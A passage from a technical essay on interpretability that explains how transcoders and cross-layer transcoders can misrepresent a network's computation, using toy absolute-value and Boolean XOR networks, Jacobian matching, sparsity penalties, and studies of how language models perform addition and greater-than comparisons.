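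With w = 1 and b = 2, the feature is p × ReLU(p·x − 2). When the input is p, p·x is 3, the activation is 1 and the output is exactly right. Lowering the input's first coordinate to 0.5 should change only one output, but the feature lowers all three.

| First three inputs | Outputs of the network | Outputs of the datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
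| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The transcoder feature introduces a false interaction between the inputs. With the third input held at 1, the interaction contrast between the first two inputs, measured on the first output, is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 for the network and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the feature. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the feature computes an AND of three coordinates that the network handles separately. An attribution graph for p would show three inputs converging on one node that feeds three outputs, but the network has three separate paths.

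The table leaves out the transcoder's other features. Some of them would switch on as the input moves away from p and make up part of the difference.

Ordinary training data rarely exposes the error. The example feature is active only when the first three coordinates add up to more than 2, which requires all three to be nonzero. If each coordinate is nonzero one time in ten, the feature is active on about one in 48,000 random inputs.

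Switching the feature off doesn't reveal the error either, because it removes all three coordinates at once, as with the "red square" node. To reveal the error, one has to change the coordinates separately or by only part of their value.

Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a cross-layer transcoder with no error on its training distribution might have learned a fundamentally different function from the model's. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) proves that for any finite set of inputs, some ReLU network has whatever outputs we choose at those inputs and whatever responses we choose to small changes around them. Correct outputs on a finite set of inputs therefore don't determine how a network responds when those inputs change slightly.

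### Comparing Jacobians

The Jacobian of a layer is the table of those responses. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes, starting from a particular input. At p, the first three rows and columns of the network's Jacobian are

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and those of the datapoint feature are

(1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1).

The network's table is diagonal because each output depends on its own input. The feature's is a block of ones because each output depends on all three. (At p the other coordinates are zero, where the absolute value has a kink. Software normally counts the slope there as zero.)

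Olah argues that the Jacobian across many inputs describes a single layer's mechanism well, and in one respect better than the weights do. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not what the layer does or its Jacobian.

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two tables to the transcoder's training loss:

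‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In the example, six entries are 1 where they should be 0, so the penalty at p is 6.

Computing the full tables would be far too expensive for a language model. With 4,000 numbers in the residual stream, each table has 16 million entries for every token. The cheap version picks a random direction v and compares only how the two layers respond to a small step that way. If v has length 1 and there are K input coordinates, the average of

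K × ‖J_MLP·v − J_transcoder·v‖²

over random directions equals the full penalty. A step along the first coordinate, for instance, changes the network's outputs by (1, 0, 0) and the feature's by (1, 1, 1), a squared difference of 2. The second and third coordinates also give 2 each, and the total is 6.

The Jacobian penalty comes from work on training one network to imitate another. Czarnecki and colleagues matched derivatives in 2017, and they also used random vectors to avoid computing the full table of derivatives. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, proved that matching Jacobians is approximately the same as matching outputs after adding a little random noise to the inputs. This explains why the penalty catches a datapoint feature, which is right at p but wrong all around it. If the noise has variance σ² in each coordinate, the noise in the second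 and third coordinates wrongly moves the first output and adds an expected squared error of 2σ². The total over three outputs is 6σ², which equals the Jacobian penalty times σ².

### What Jacobian matching fixed, and its limits

Adding the penalty to the run with 5% repetition removed the datapoint feature. The features for the first three coordinates were still slightly rotated, so the transcoder did not fully recover the network's own neurons.

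A transcoder can also satisfy the penalty without becoming faithful. Olah observed features with large weights and very negative biases. These features barely activate but strongly affect the Jacobian. Researchers who study adversarial attacks call this kind of problem gradient masking.

Suppose the transcoder keeps the example datapoint feature and adds one with activation ReLU(100x₁ − 99.99), which subtracts 0.01 times its activation from the second and third outputs. At p its activation is 0.01, so it changes those outputs by only 0.0001. But its slope is 100, so it lowers their derivatives with respect to x₁ by 1, which exactly cancels the false effect of the first input. Two more features can do the same for the second and third inputs. The Jacobian at p is then correct, although the output still comes from the datapoint feature. If x₁ falls below 0.9999, the correction switches off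 and the error returns.

If the penalty is activation times decoder length, this arrangement incurs about 1.73 on p, compared with 3 for the three features that compute absolute values without memorising p. If the penalty instead counts active features, the totals are 4 and 3, so memorising p no longer lowers it. This may be why Olah found that a tanh penalty, which is closer to a count, helped significantly. The note also suggests, but doesn't test, penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian. Each of the three correcting features would then add 1.41 to the penalty instead of almost nothing.

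The absolute-value network has a clean Jacobian for a transcoder to match, but a language model probably doesn't. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, Olah expects its Jacobian to have one large component for that concept and nine small ones for the others. The small components are a side effect of superposition, and a transcoder that reproduced them would be modelling noise.

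Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, found connections of this sort in small networks that had to fit 100 concepts into 20 dimensions. When they trained the same network twice from different random starts, the useful connections were clearly positive both times, while the other connections were unrelated between the two runs. They call these other connections interference weights and think researchers can probably ignore them when asking whether a model is aligned, though they say this view needs serious scrutiny.

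So a perfect match is the wrong target for a language model. It isn't clear how close a match to aim for, because a small component might be interference or part of a real mechanism that the transcoder has missed.

Researchers have since used Jacobians to measure transcoders as well as to train them. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of replacement layers with those of the original layers in the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*. The match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. They point to sparsity as a limit, because each active feature can move the outputs in only one fixed direction. A transcoder with 50 active features can therefore respond to changes in at most 50 independent ways. The datapoint feature is the extreme case, because it can respond in only one way while the network can respond in three. Their alternative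 replaces features with units that each apply a small matrix to the input, so a single active unit can respond in many ways. At the same L0, it matched the original Jacobians substantially better.

The usual score is the cosine similarity between the two tables, which is 1 for a perfect match. The datapoint feature scores 0.58 at p. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports about 0.3 for a transcoder on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Too few active features would also lower the score, as would interference that the transcoder rightly leaves out, so the Gemma result doesn't mean that the transcoder has memorised inputs or fused concepts.

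### Faithfulness and simplicity

Olah sorts the common complaints about SAEs and transcoders into failures of faithfulness, where the transcoder uses a different mechanism from the model, and failures of simplicity, where it captures the right mechanism in a needlessly complicated way. An example of the second is using many separate features to approximate a continuous quantity. Olah considers unfaithfulness more serious because it leads researchers to false conclusions about the model, while needless complexity makes the model harder to understand. Many complaints involve both, and faithfulness is probably a matter of degree.

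The datapoint feature is clearly unfaithful. An "elephant" circuit drawn with 50 attribute edges is closer to a failure of simplicity, because it still predicts what happens when one attribute changes, provided the edges are right. A fused node can fail in either way. "Red square" and "red circle" nodes may only make a colour circuit harder to read. But if the model also represents pale red squares, the "red square" node makes the squareness fade along with the redness. This is the same error as lowering three outputs when one input falls.

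## A two-step logic circuit that a cross-layer transcoder draws as one step

The datapoint feature merged three calculations that the absolute-value network does side by side in one layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also merge calculations that happen one after the other, because its features write to later layers as well as their own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this on a network small enough to check by hand. The researchers set the weights, so they know the true circuit.

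### The network

The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1, and it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when its two inputs differ. So the whole expression is true when a differs from b and c also differs from d, which happens for 4 of the 16 possible inputs.

There are two MLP layers, a residual stream and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

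e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Each of these nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream, so superposition plays no part.

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then a − b is 2, so e is 1, and b − a is −2, so f is 0. Similarly, g is 0 and h is 1. The second layer computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the expression is true.

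If c changes to 1, c and d are equal. Both g and h are then ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, while e is still 1. The second layer computes 1 − 1 = 0, and the expression is false.

The second-layer neuron outputs 1 when both XORs are true and 0 in the other three cases, so the interaction contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

### What the transcoders learned

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 JumpReLU features per layer on all 16 inputs, and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for comparison. The CLT and the PLTs all reconstructed their target outputs perfectly. But with a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT had no active features in the second layer and reconstructed both layers' outputs with eight features in the first.

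Four of the eight features each correspond to one input combination that makes the expression true. On the true input above, only the feature for (1, −1, −1, 1) is active. It writes e and h through its first decoder and i through its second. A single threshold can detect such a combination, because a − b − c + d equals 4 on this input and at most 2 on any other.

The other four features each detect that one of the XORs is false, and they cancel the outputs that should be off. On false inputs, two or three features are active at once. Together, the eight features act as a lookup table from input combinations to answers.

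The PLT for the second layer learned the same step the network uses. Its encoder has nonzero weights only for e, f, g and h, and it activates only on the true inputs. A PLT needs a feature in the second layer because only features there can write that layer's output. The PLT could still have read a, b, c and d directly, since they remain in the residual stream, but that would have taken four features instead of one.

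### The missing arrows

On the true input, the correct diagram has arrows from a and b to e, from c and d to h, and from e and h to i. The CLT's diagram has arrows from all four inputs to one feature, and from that feature directly to the answer. It is missing the arrows from e and h to i.

This is a hidden interaction because the network combines "a differs from b" with "c differs from d" in its second layer, but the diagram shows a single node passing a signal on. As with the "red square" feature, the replacement model still combines the two conditions, but too early, in the feature's encoder.

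The diagram also contains a false interaction. In the network, e depends only on a and b, but the CLT feature that writes e on this input is fully active only if c and d also match its pattern.

As in the earlier examples, switching off the whole feature wouldn't reveal either error, because subtracting e and h together from the original network changes the answer to false, as the diagram predicts. Removing e alone does reveal the missing step, because i falls to 0 in the network even though the diagram has no arrow from e to i.

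### Concepts that persist across layers

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder is a dictionary that reads and writes several layers at once, and the CLT is a variant of it. They argued that a transformer with more layers than a calculation needs may spread one step over several layers, which then work almost in parallel. This is called cross-layer superposition, and it is a good reason to give features several decoders.

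For example, two layers might each compute half of ReLU(a − b − 1) from the original inputs and write it in the same direction. One feature with two decoders would describe this correctly, while per-layer transcoders (PLTs) would show two features where the model has one step.

Lindsey and colleagues also expected crosscoders to need fewer features for concepts that persist across layers. In their example, a later layer combines two such concepts, say with an AND, to form a third. Separate SAEs would need 13 features to show this, counting every layer where each concept appears, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. The third concept is still its own node in their ideal picture, with arrows from the other two, but the Boolean CLT drops that node.

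Shorter diagrams are therefore ambiguous evidence. Ameisen and colleagues report that the average path from input to output has length 2.3 with CLTs and 3.7 with PLTs, and they count this among the most important advantages of CLTs. Some of the difference presumably comes from removing repeats, such as the chain of Copenhagen features, but in the Boolean network the path is shorter because a step is missing.

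A feature's decoders don't distinguish the two cases. In open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features whose encoders don't line up with a neuron generally have more than 0.8 of their decoder norm in later layers. This could mean that the concepts persist or that the features skip steps. Decoder norms can also mislead in crosscoders. *fmxcoders* reports that they spread evenly over the layers even though only one or two layers, on average, effectively drive each feature's activation.

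One test proposed for the Boolean network compares the directions in which the two layers write. If the first layer's direction is largely orthogonal to the second's, the test counts this as unambiguous evidence of a separate intermediate step. This works in the Boolean network, where e, h and i have their own dimensions, but it seems too strong for a language model. Lindsey and colleagues found that the direction for one feature often drifts substantially across layers, and their evidence suggests that MLPs relay many features along a new axis without changing them nonlinearly. The test could therefore count a relayed concept as a separate step.

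Their causal test is better. It removes the first layer's output from the second layer's input and leaves everything else in place. In the Boolean network, the second layer then computes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 on every input, so the network can no longer detect a true expression. In the example where two layers each write half the signal, the same removal changes nothing, because the second layer never used the first layer's output.

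Ablating a whole neuron can't make this distinction. Removing one of the two parallel neurons would also weaken the signal, even though neither feeds the other.

The test still has trouble with amplification, where one layer computes a concept and the next layer strengthens it. Cutting the link would weaken the output even though the second layer computes nothing new. To find out whether the second layer combines two concepts, one can remove each concept separately and calculate the interaction contrast, which would be zero if the layer only added and amplified the two signals.

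### Why an extra decoder is cheap

The usual sparsity penalty favours the CLT's mistake, so it is not just bad luck in training. In the loss from *Circuit Tracing*, the penalty on a feature depends on its activation times the length of all its decoder vectors concatenated into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the concatenated vector has length √N, while the separate lengths add up to N. For a feature that writes to 16 layers, the penalty therefore uses a length of 4 instead of 16.

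The table compares the sparsity penalties on the Boolean network's true input. It leaves out the tanh for now and assumes that the neurons output 0 or 1.

| Active features | Number active | Penalty with joined decoders | Penalty with separate lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each for e, h and i | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One for e and h together, one for i | 2 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| One that writes e, h and i | 1 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

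The first row shows the correct circuit. The second fuses two concepts within a layer, and the third also skips a layer. Each change lowers the penalty when the decoders are joined. On the other 12 inputs, all three designs can have the same penalty, because the dictionary's 32 features are enough to give each of the 16 input combinations its own feature.

The trained CLT didn't reach this ideal, averaging about two active features per input, while the network's own neurons average 1.25. The researchers standardised the outputs before training, so an inactive neuron probably became a negative target that some feature had to produce. The incentive to skip a layer doesn't depend on the standardisation, but the table doesn't show the loss of the actual run.

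The tanh further reduces the penalty for extra decoders. If its constant c is 1 and a feature with an activation of 1 writes a vector of length 1, the penalty is tanh(1), or 0.76. Writing a second vector of the same length to another layer raises the penalty by only 0.13, while using a new feature to write that vector adds another 0.76.

A shallow circuit often needs a larger dictionary of features than a deep one, but this doesn't necessarily push the CLT back towards the real steps. The penalty applies to features that are active on an input, and a lookup table can have thousands of entries with only one active at a time.

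CLTs that keep a fixed number of features per token have the same problem, since the count ignores how many layers each feature writes to. *Cross-Layer TopK* ranks features by activation times the length of their joined decoders, so writing to more layers helps a feature get selected. In its CLT for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B, layer 3 has an average of 13.8 active features per token and the last layer has 0.9. The early layers get this many even though they are easy to reconstruct. The paper attributes this to their ability to write to all later layers while adding little to the feature count.

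The Boolean network study found a similar shift towards early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Its argument predicts this shift, but a model whose early concepts persisted could also produce it.

### Objections to the Boolean example

The network has only 16 possible inputs, and the researchers acknowledge that a lookup table may be infeasible for anything much larger. An AND of ten XORs would need 20 neurons in the first layer and one in the second, but a lookup table with one feature for each input that makes it true would need 1,024 features. Language-model dictionaries can hold far more features than that, but not one for every combination of concepts. They would more likely memorise the common combinations, as the transcoder did with Olah's repeated input.

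One reader asked for a test on inputs other than +1 and −1, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reader said the researchers should find inputs where the CLT fails and check whether the PLT does better. Georg Lange, who trained the CLTs, thought the test was worthwhile but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions. For example, two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and their answers would be the same on every input.

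The Boolean network turns out to be a good example of Lange's point. Consider a one-step circuit that adds up four units of the form

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

with one unit for each choice of signs. It agrees with the two-step network on all 16 inputs, and also on every input in between, as long as a, b, c and d stay between −1 and 1. The two circuits do differ further out. With a = 1.5, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original gives 0.5 and the one-step version gives 0.

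The trained CLT is a different circuit, and it may well fail on intermediate inputs because JumpReLU features switch on abruptly. Testing it on those inputs would be useful, but success wouldn't show that it had captured the second step. Setting e to zero between the layers is enough to distinguish the two circuits.

Another reader asked whether the error matters, given that a single layer can compute this function. Lange replied that no one-layer CLT can be faithful to this network, because the network uses two steps, and that a CLT is supposed to show researchers how the model solved the task. That answer is convincing for circuit diagrams, but someone who only wanted to predict the network's outputs would have no reason to prefer the PLT.

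The same reader suggested that the researchers had only found one case where a CLT missed a middle-layer feature. Lange agreed, but argued that the penalty makes such misses systematic, and said that the team was working on more cases. The abstract of the ICML version mentions only the Boolean network and "preliminary evidence" from language models. The arithmetic is solid support for the claim that the penalty favors skipping the middle-layer feature, and a CLT has been shown to do so in one network.

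### Separate norms and shorter reach

The researchers think the most promising near-term fix is to measure the decoder length for each layer separately and add the lengths, so that the penalty for writing to N layers is about N. They hadn't trained a CLT this way.

Lindsey and colleagues already used separate lengths in their 2024 crosscoders, though they noted that joined decoders give a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues used crosscoders to compare two models. They report that separate lengths, unlike a joint length, encourage features that belong to only one of the models. It seems plausible that separate lengths would also encourage features that belong to one layer.

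But the table suggests that this would only be a partial fix. With separate lengths, the feature that writes e, h and i has a penalty of 2.41, the same as using a second-layer feature for i. Skipping the layer would no longer reduce the CLT's penalty, but fusing e with h still would.

The tanh weakens the fix further. Summing the separate lengths inside it raises the penalty for the second decoder in the earlier example from 0.13 to 0.20, still far below the 0.76 for a new feature. This may explain why someone who briefly tried summed lengths on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The range of decoder lengths also grew, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. Applying a separate tanh to each layer's decoder would raise the second decoder's penalty to 0.76.

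The other proposal is to limit how far a feature can write, for example to the next five layers. A feature at the start of a deep model could then no longer write directly to the end. Training would also take much less compute. An 80-layer model needs 3,240 sets of decoders if every layer can write to itself and all later layers, but roughly 400 if each layer has about five.

Lindsey and colleagues tried crosscoders with windows of different widths, from one layer to the whole model. The loss changed fairly evenly as the window widened, so no width stood out as the best compromise between performance and compute. But they were measuring loss, and a window with slightly worse loss might still give more faithful circuits.

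The researchers acknowledge that a feature could still skip steps inside its window. The Boolean network's two steps are in adjacent layers, so any window that includes the next layer would leave the lookup table intact.

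## Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The lookup features that replaced the Boolean network's second step were an error, because the network stores no table of answers. Ameisen and colleagues found similar-looking features when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9. This feature is a fused node by definition, but it may also be a real step in the model, since no model can add two numbers without some unit that depends on both.

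### The graph for 36 + 59

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". There are only 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could run all of them and plot each feature's activity on a square with one point per problem. A diagonal line means the feature depends on the sum, and a regular grid of dots means it depends on the last digits. The plot describes the feature completely for these problems, which is rarely possible for features about sport or geography.

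In the graph, operand features respond to one of the two numbers. For example, "_9" responds to a number ending in 9, and "~59" responds to a number near 59. Sum features, such as "sum = _5", respond to a property of the answer. Lookup features lie between the operand and sum features and respond to a combination of the two numbers.

The model computes the ones digit and the rough size of the answer on separate paths. On the ones-digit path, "_6" and "_9" feed the lookup feature "_6 + _9", which feeds "sum = _5". On the magnitude path, features for each number's approximate size feed a lookup feature for "near 36 plus near 60", which feeds "sum ~92". A third path, of moderate precision, runs between these two. The paths meet at "sum = _95", a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95. The estimate of 92 is slightly off, but 95 is the only number within five of it that ends in 5.

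The same structure appears in the virtual weights, which don't depend on the prompt. Features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the features for "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and other pairs whose sum ends in 5. So the replacement model in effect looks up the ones digit in a memorised addition table.

### Why a sum feature takes two steps

It would be simpler if "sum = _5" read the two numbers directly. A short argument by Ameisen and colleagues shows why it can't. Attention copies information about both numbers to the "=" token, and a feature there adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. If x is the first number and y the second, the value before the threshold has the form

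f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

where u and v can be any functions at all and c is a constant. Now suppose that a feature for "sum = 5" is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. Exchanging the second numbers gives 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, and

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides equal u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4) + 2c. If both values on the left are above the threshold, their total is more than twice the threshold, so at least one value on the right must be above it too. The feature therefore also fires for a sum of 4 or a sum of 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It amounts to the fact that the interaction contrast of f is always zero.

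Some features of two numbers satisfy the constraint. "Sum of at least 5" is possible in one step, with f(x, y) = x + y and a threshold of 4.5. "_6 + _9" is also possible: if the feature is active on 36 + 59 and 46 + 29, exchanging the second numbers gives 36 + 29 and 46 + 59, which again end in 6 and 9. "Sum near 92" is not possible, because a feature active on 32 + 60 and 60 + 32 must also be active on 32 + 32 or 60 + 60, whose sums, 64 and 120, are not near 92. That explains why the magnitude path also needs a lookup feature, and why that feature covers only a small region of the plot.

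The constraint also applies to the model if each of its neurons applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs, as Ameisen and colleagues describe. Haiku would then also need an intermediate step, with units that depend on both numbers but do not yet represent the sum. This is the best reason to think that fusing is not an error here, because a dictionary with only factored features for "_6" and "_9" at this step would leave out something the model has to do.

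Many sets of units other than pairs of digits satisfy the constraint, so the argument doesn't show that the model's intermediate units are pairs of digits. The argument also doesn't cover every architecture. The Llama 3 models use gated MLPs, where a neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which (the gate) is first passed through a nonlinear function. Such a neuron can pick out one value of x + y in a single step. For example, if the gate is x + y − 4.5 and the other sum is 5.5 − x − y, the product is positive for whole numbers x and y only when they add up to 5.

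### Splitting credit between two necessary inputs

As with any two converging edges, the graph doesn't show whether "_6 + _9" needs both digits, and it can mislead about how much each one matters. In a made-up example, the edge from "_6" is 0.8, the edge from "_9" is 0.7, and the node's threshold is 1.0. The node's value is 1.5, and someone who reads the edges as shares of credit would give 53% to "_6" and 47% to "_9". But the total is only 0.7 without "_6" and 0.8 without "_9", both below the threshold. Removing either input therefore reduces the node's value from 1.5 to 0, so in that sense each input is responsible for all of it.

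Zeroing one input would distinguish this node from one with a threshold of 0.5, which either input alone can activate. But zeroing features often had too little effect on the output, so Ameisen and colleagues instead set each feature to the negative of its original value.

| Change | Total input | Node with threshold 1.0 | Node with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "_6" set to zero | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
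| "_9" set to zero | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "_6" reversed | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| "_9" reversed | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Reversing an input turns off both nodes in this example, so an experiment that only reverses inputs can't distinguish them. The interaction contrast, calculated by zeroing inputs, is 1.5 for the first node and 0 for the second. For "_6 + _9", the plot over all 10,000 problems is better evidence that the feature requires both digits.

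### Suppressing 6 gives 98

When Ameisen and colleagues reversed "_6", the whole ones-digit path weakened, including "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and "sum = _95". The magnitude path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 with high confidence instead of 95. Reversing the features for approximate size weakened the magnitude path and left the ones digit unchanged.

The model may have answered 98 because, with the 6 suppressed, it added 9 to itself, which gives 18 and a last digit of 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should leave 6 + 6 and produce 92, but the model answered 91. One success in two attempts is weak support for this explanation, and the researchers themselves say such numerology should be treated with caution.

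The tens digit, which is more informative, stayed at 9 in both cases, as one would expect if the two paths are separate. Reversing "_6 + _9" itself spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, which suggests that the rest of the model still estimated the sum fairly well but could no longer determine the last digit.

The drop in "_6 + _9" after reversing "_6" is weaker evidence than the downstream changes in the sum features and the answer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that steering will almost certainly confirm a direct edge, because with attention frozen it measures the same linear effect that the graph shows. The drop was therefore nearly guaranteed, but the downstream changes could have come out differently.

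The feature also affects the model's predictions outside arithmetic prompts. Anthropic researchers found it active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year 1995. The year before the journal published its first volume ended in 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "_9 + _9", the prediction changed to 1998. Later parts of the model evidently use the direction that the feature writes. But the test doesn't show how the model produces that direction, since steering adds or subtracts it directly.

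### A lookup feature mistaken for a sum feature

Before they had the plots, Ameisen and colleagues labelled a "_6 + _9" feature as "sum = _5" because they saw that a number ending in 5 came next in the texts that activated it most.

It is easy to mislabel this feature as "sum ends in 5" because every example that activates it fits both that label and the correct one, "first number ends in 6 and second ends in 9". Of the 10,000 problems, 1,000 have a sum ending in 5, and only 100 of those fit the correct label. Someone who sees only examples from the 100 cannot tell that the feature is inactive on the other 900. The two are easy to distinguish in the plot, where a sum feature forms diagonal lines and this one forms a grid of dots.

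The wrong label would also have changed the meaning of the graph. If the node were labeled "sum = _5", its incoming edges would appear to show the model computing a general property of the sum in one step, which the parallelogram constraint rules out. The nodes and edges would be the same, but the explanation would no longer include the table of digit pairs. A diagram's labels can therefore hide a step, as its features can.

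Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse the problem must be for the dozens of similar features involved in refusing requests. Those features have no equivalent of the 10,000-problem plot, and a label based on top examples could easily mention only one of the two concepts a feature requires.

### Numbers on a helix

The feature "_6 + _9" could still be a unit of the dictionary rather than one the model uses to add. Two studies of other models describe addition without a table of digit pairs, but they disagree about the mechanism used instead.

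In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three open models, mainly GPT-J (6 billion parameters). They found that the models represent a number *n* by a linear component, which grows with *n*, and by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together these form a generalised helix. On the circle of period 10, adding 1 moves a number 36 degrees, so its position depends only on its last digit.

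Adding numbers then means adding angles. A last digit of 6 is at 216 degrees and a 9 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. In their account, attention heads in GPT-J copy the helices for a and b to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 use that helix to produce the answer.

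They tested the helix by running GPT-J on one problem and inserting the representation of a number from another. The real activations raised the logit of the second problem's answer by 8.34. A helix fitted to those activations raised it by 7.21, and a standard statistical summary with the same number of components (PCA) raised it by 6.13. That is good evidence that the model uses something close to the helix. The evidence for the Clock algorithm itself is weaker, because they could not isolate the step that builds the helix for a + b. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

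cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

but did not find the multiplication in the network.

If the model does rotate angles, it uses one procedure for all 100 pairs of digits rather than storing 6 + 9 separately, and the dictionary has divided that procedure into separate features. The sparsity penalty encourages this, as it did with "red square".

However, the helix and the table are less opposed than they sound. GPT-J's neurons are ordinary ones, so each must apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum, and any rotation has to come from many such neurons. Suppose that one of them reads only the circles of period 10 and computes

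cos(36°·(a − 6)) + cos(36°·(b − 9))

The result is 2 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and 1.81 when one of the digits is off by one. With a threshold of 1.5, this neuron responds to nine neighbouring pairs of digits. If it also reads the circles of period 2 and 5 in the same way, the correct pair scores 6 and every other pair scores at most 3.5, so with a threshold of 5 it responds only to "_6 + _9". A model that represents numbers on a helix could therefore contain sharp lookup units, blurred ones or a mixture.

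The neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark examined look like thresholded waves of this kind. They fitted periodic functions of a, b and a + b to the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons, and inserting the fits preserved about 75% of the performance achieved with the neurons' real values. Ameisen and colleagues noticed that some of Haiku's important features have similar plots, but they also found features for sums that start with 9 or 95, which periodic functions don't describe.

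### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied single neurons and concluded that models do arithmetic with neither an algorithm nor memorised answers. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough for arithmetic. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and some of them raise the scores of answers that fit the pattern. No single neuron determines the answer, and the correct answer scores highest because many of these heuristics raise its score at once.

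An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of pattern. The researchers then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems.

If single neurons hold rules like these, one could also hold a rule for 6 + 9, and the lookup feature would then belong to the model. But the listed types are ranges, remainders, digit patterns and equal operands, and none is for a pair of digits. The patterns apply to one of the two numbers or to the result. Ameisen and colleagues match the patterns in one number to their operand features and the patterns in the result to their sum features, so the lookup features are the new element in their graph.

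The gap in the list is only weak evidence against lookup neurons. To test a neuron for a result pattern, the procedure multiplies the neuron's activity by how strongly it promotes the correct answer. A neuron that is active on many sums but only promotes numbers between 150 and 180 can therefore be mistaken for a detector of that range. Llama's gated neurons may also not need a lookup step, as in the example of a sum of 5. Nikankin and colleagues report similar results for GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which have ungated neurons, but a result neuron in those models could be using the output of earlier layers.

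Despite their different names, the two accounts and the Haiku graph all have different parts of the model handling rough size and remainders, with the results combined near the end. Kantamneni and Tegmark also find the order that the parallelogram constraint requires, in which middle layers read the two numbers and later layers read their sum.

The model probably does combine the two digits, but the division into exactly one node per pair may come from the dictionary. In that case, the graph correctly shows the interaction at "_6 + _9", but a node that covers only one pair could mislead readers about what would happen if the model's own neurons were damaged. If the model stored each pair separately, damaging the entry for 6 + 9 would leave 7 + 8 intact, although both sums end in 5. If each neuron instead responds to several neighbouring pairs, damaging a few neurons would affect those pairs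 as well. None of the published interventions on Haiku settles this, because they change the features' directions rather than the neurons that produce them.

### Which years come after 1732

The greater-than task allows a closer comparison, because researchers had worked out much of the circuit in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, before anyone applied a transcoder to the model. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should favour two-digit endings above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, measured the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, which averaged 81.7%.

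Path patching identified the circuit. This method gives one connection in the model the activity from a different prompt, here one with a start year ending in 01, while the other connections keep their normal input. If the model starts to favour years that are too early, the connection matters. In this circuit, attention heads carry the start year to the last token, and MLP layers 8 to 11 do the comparison. Layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of all the later years, and layer 11 mainly raises those of the next 50. When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the probability difference was still 72.7%.

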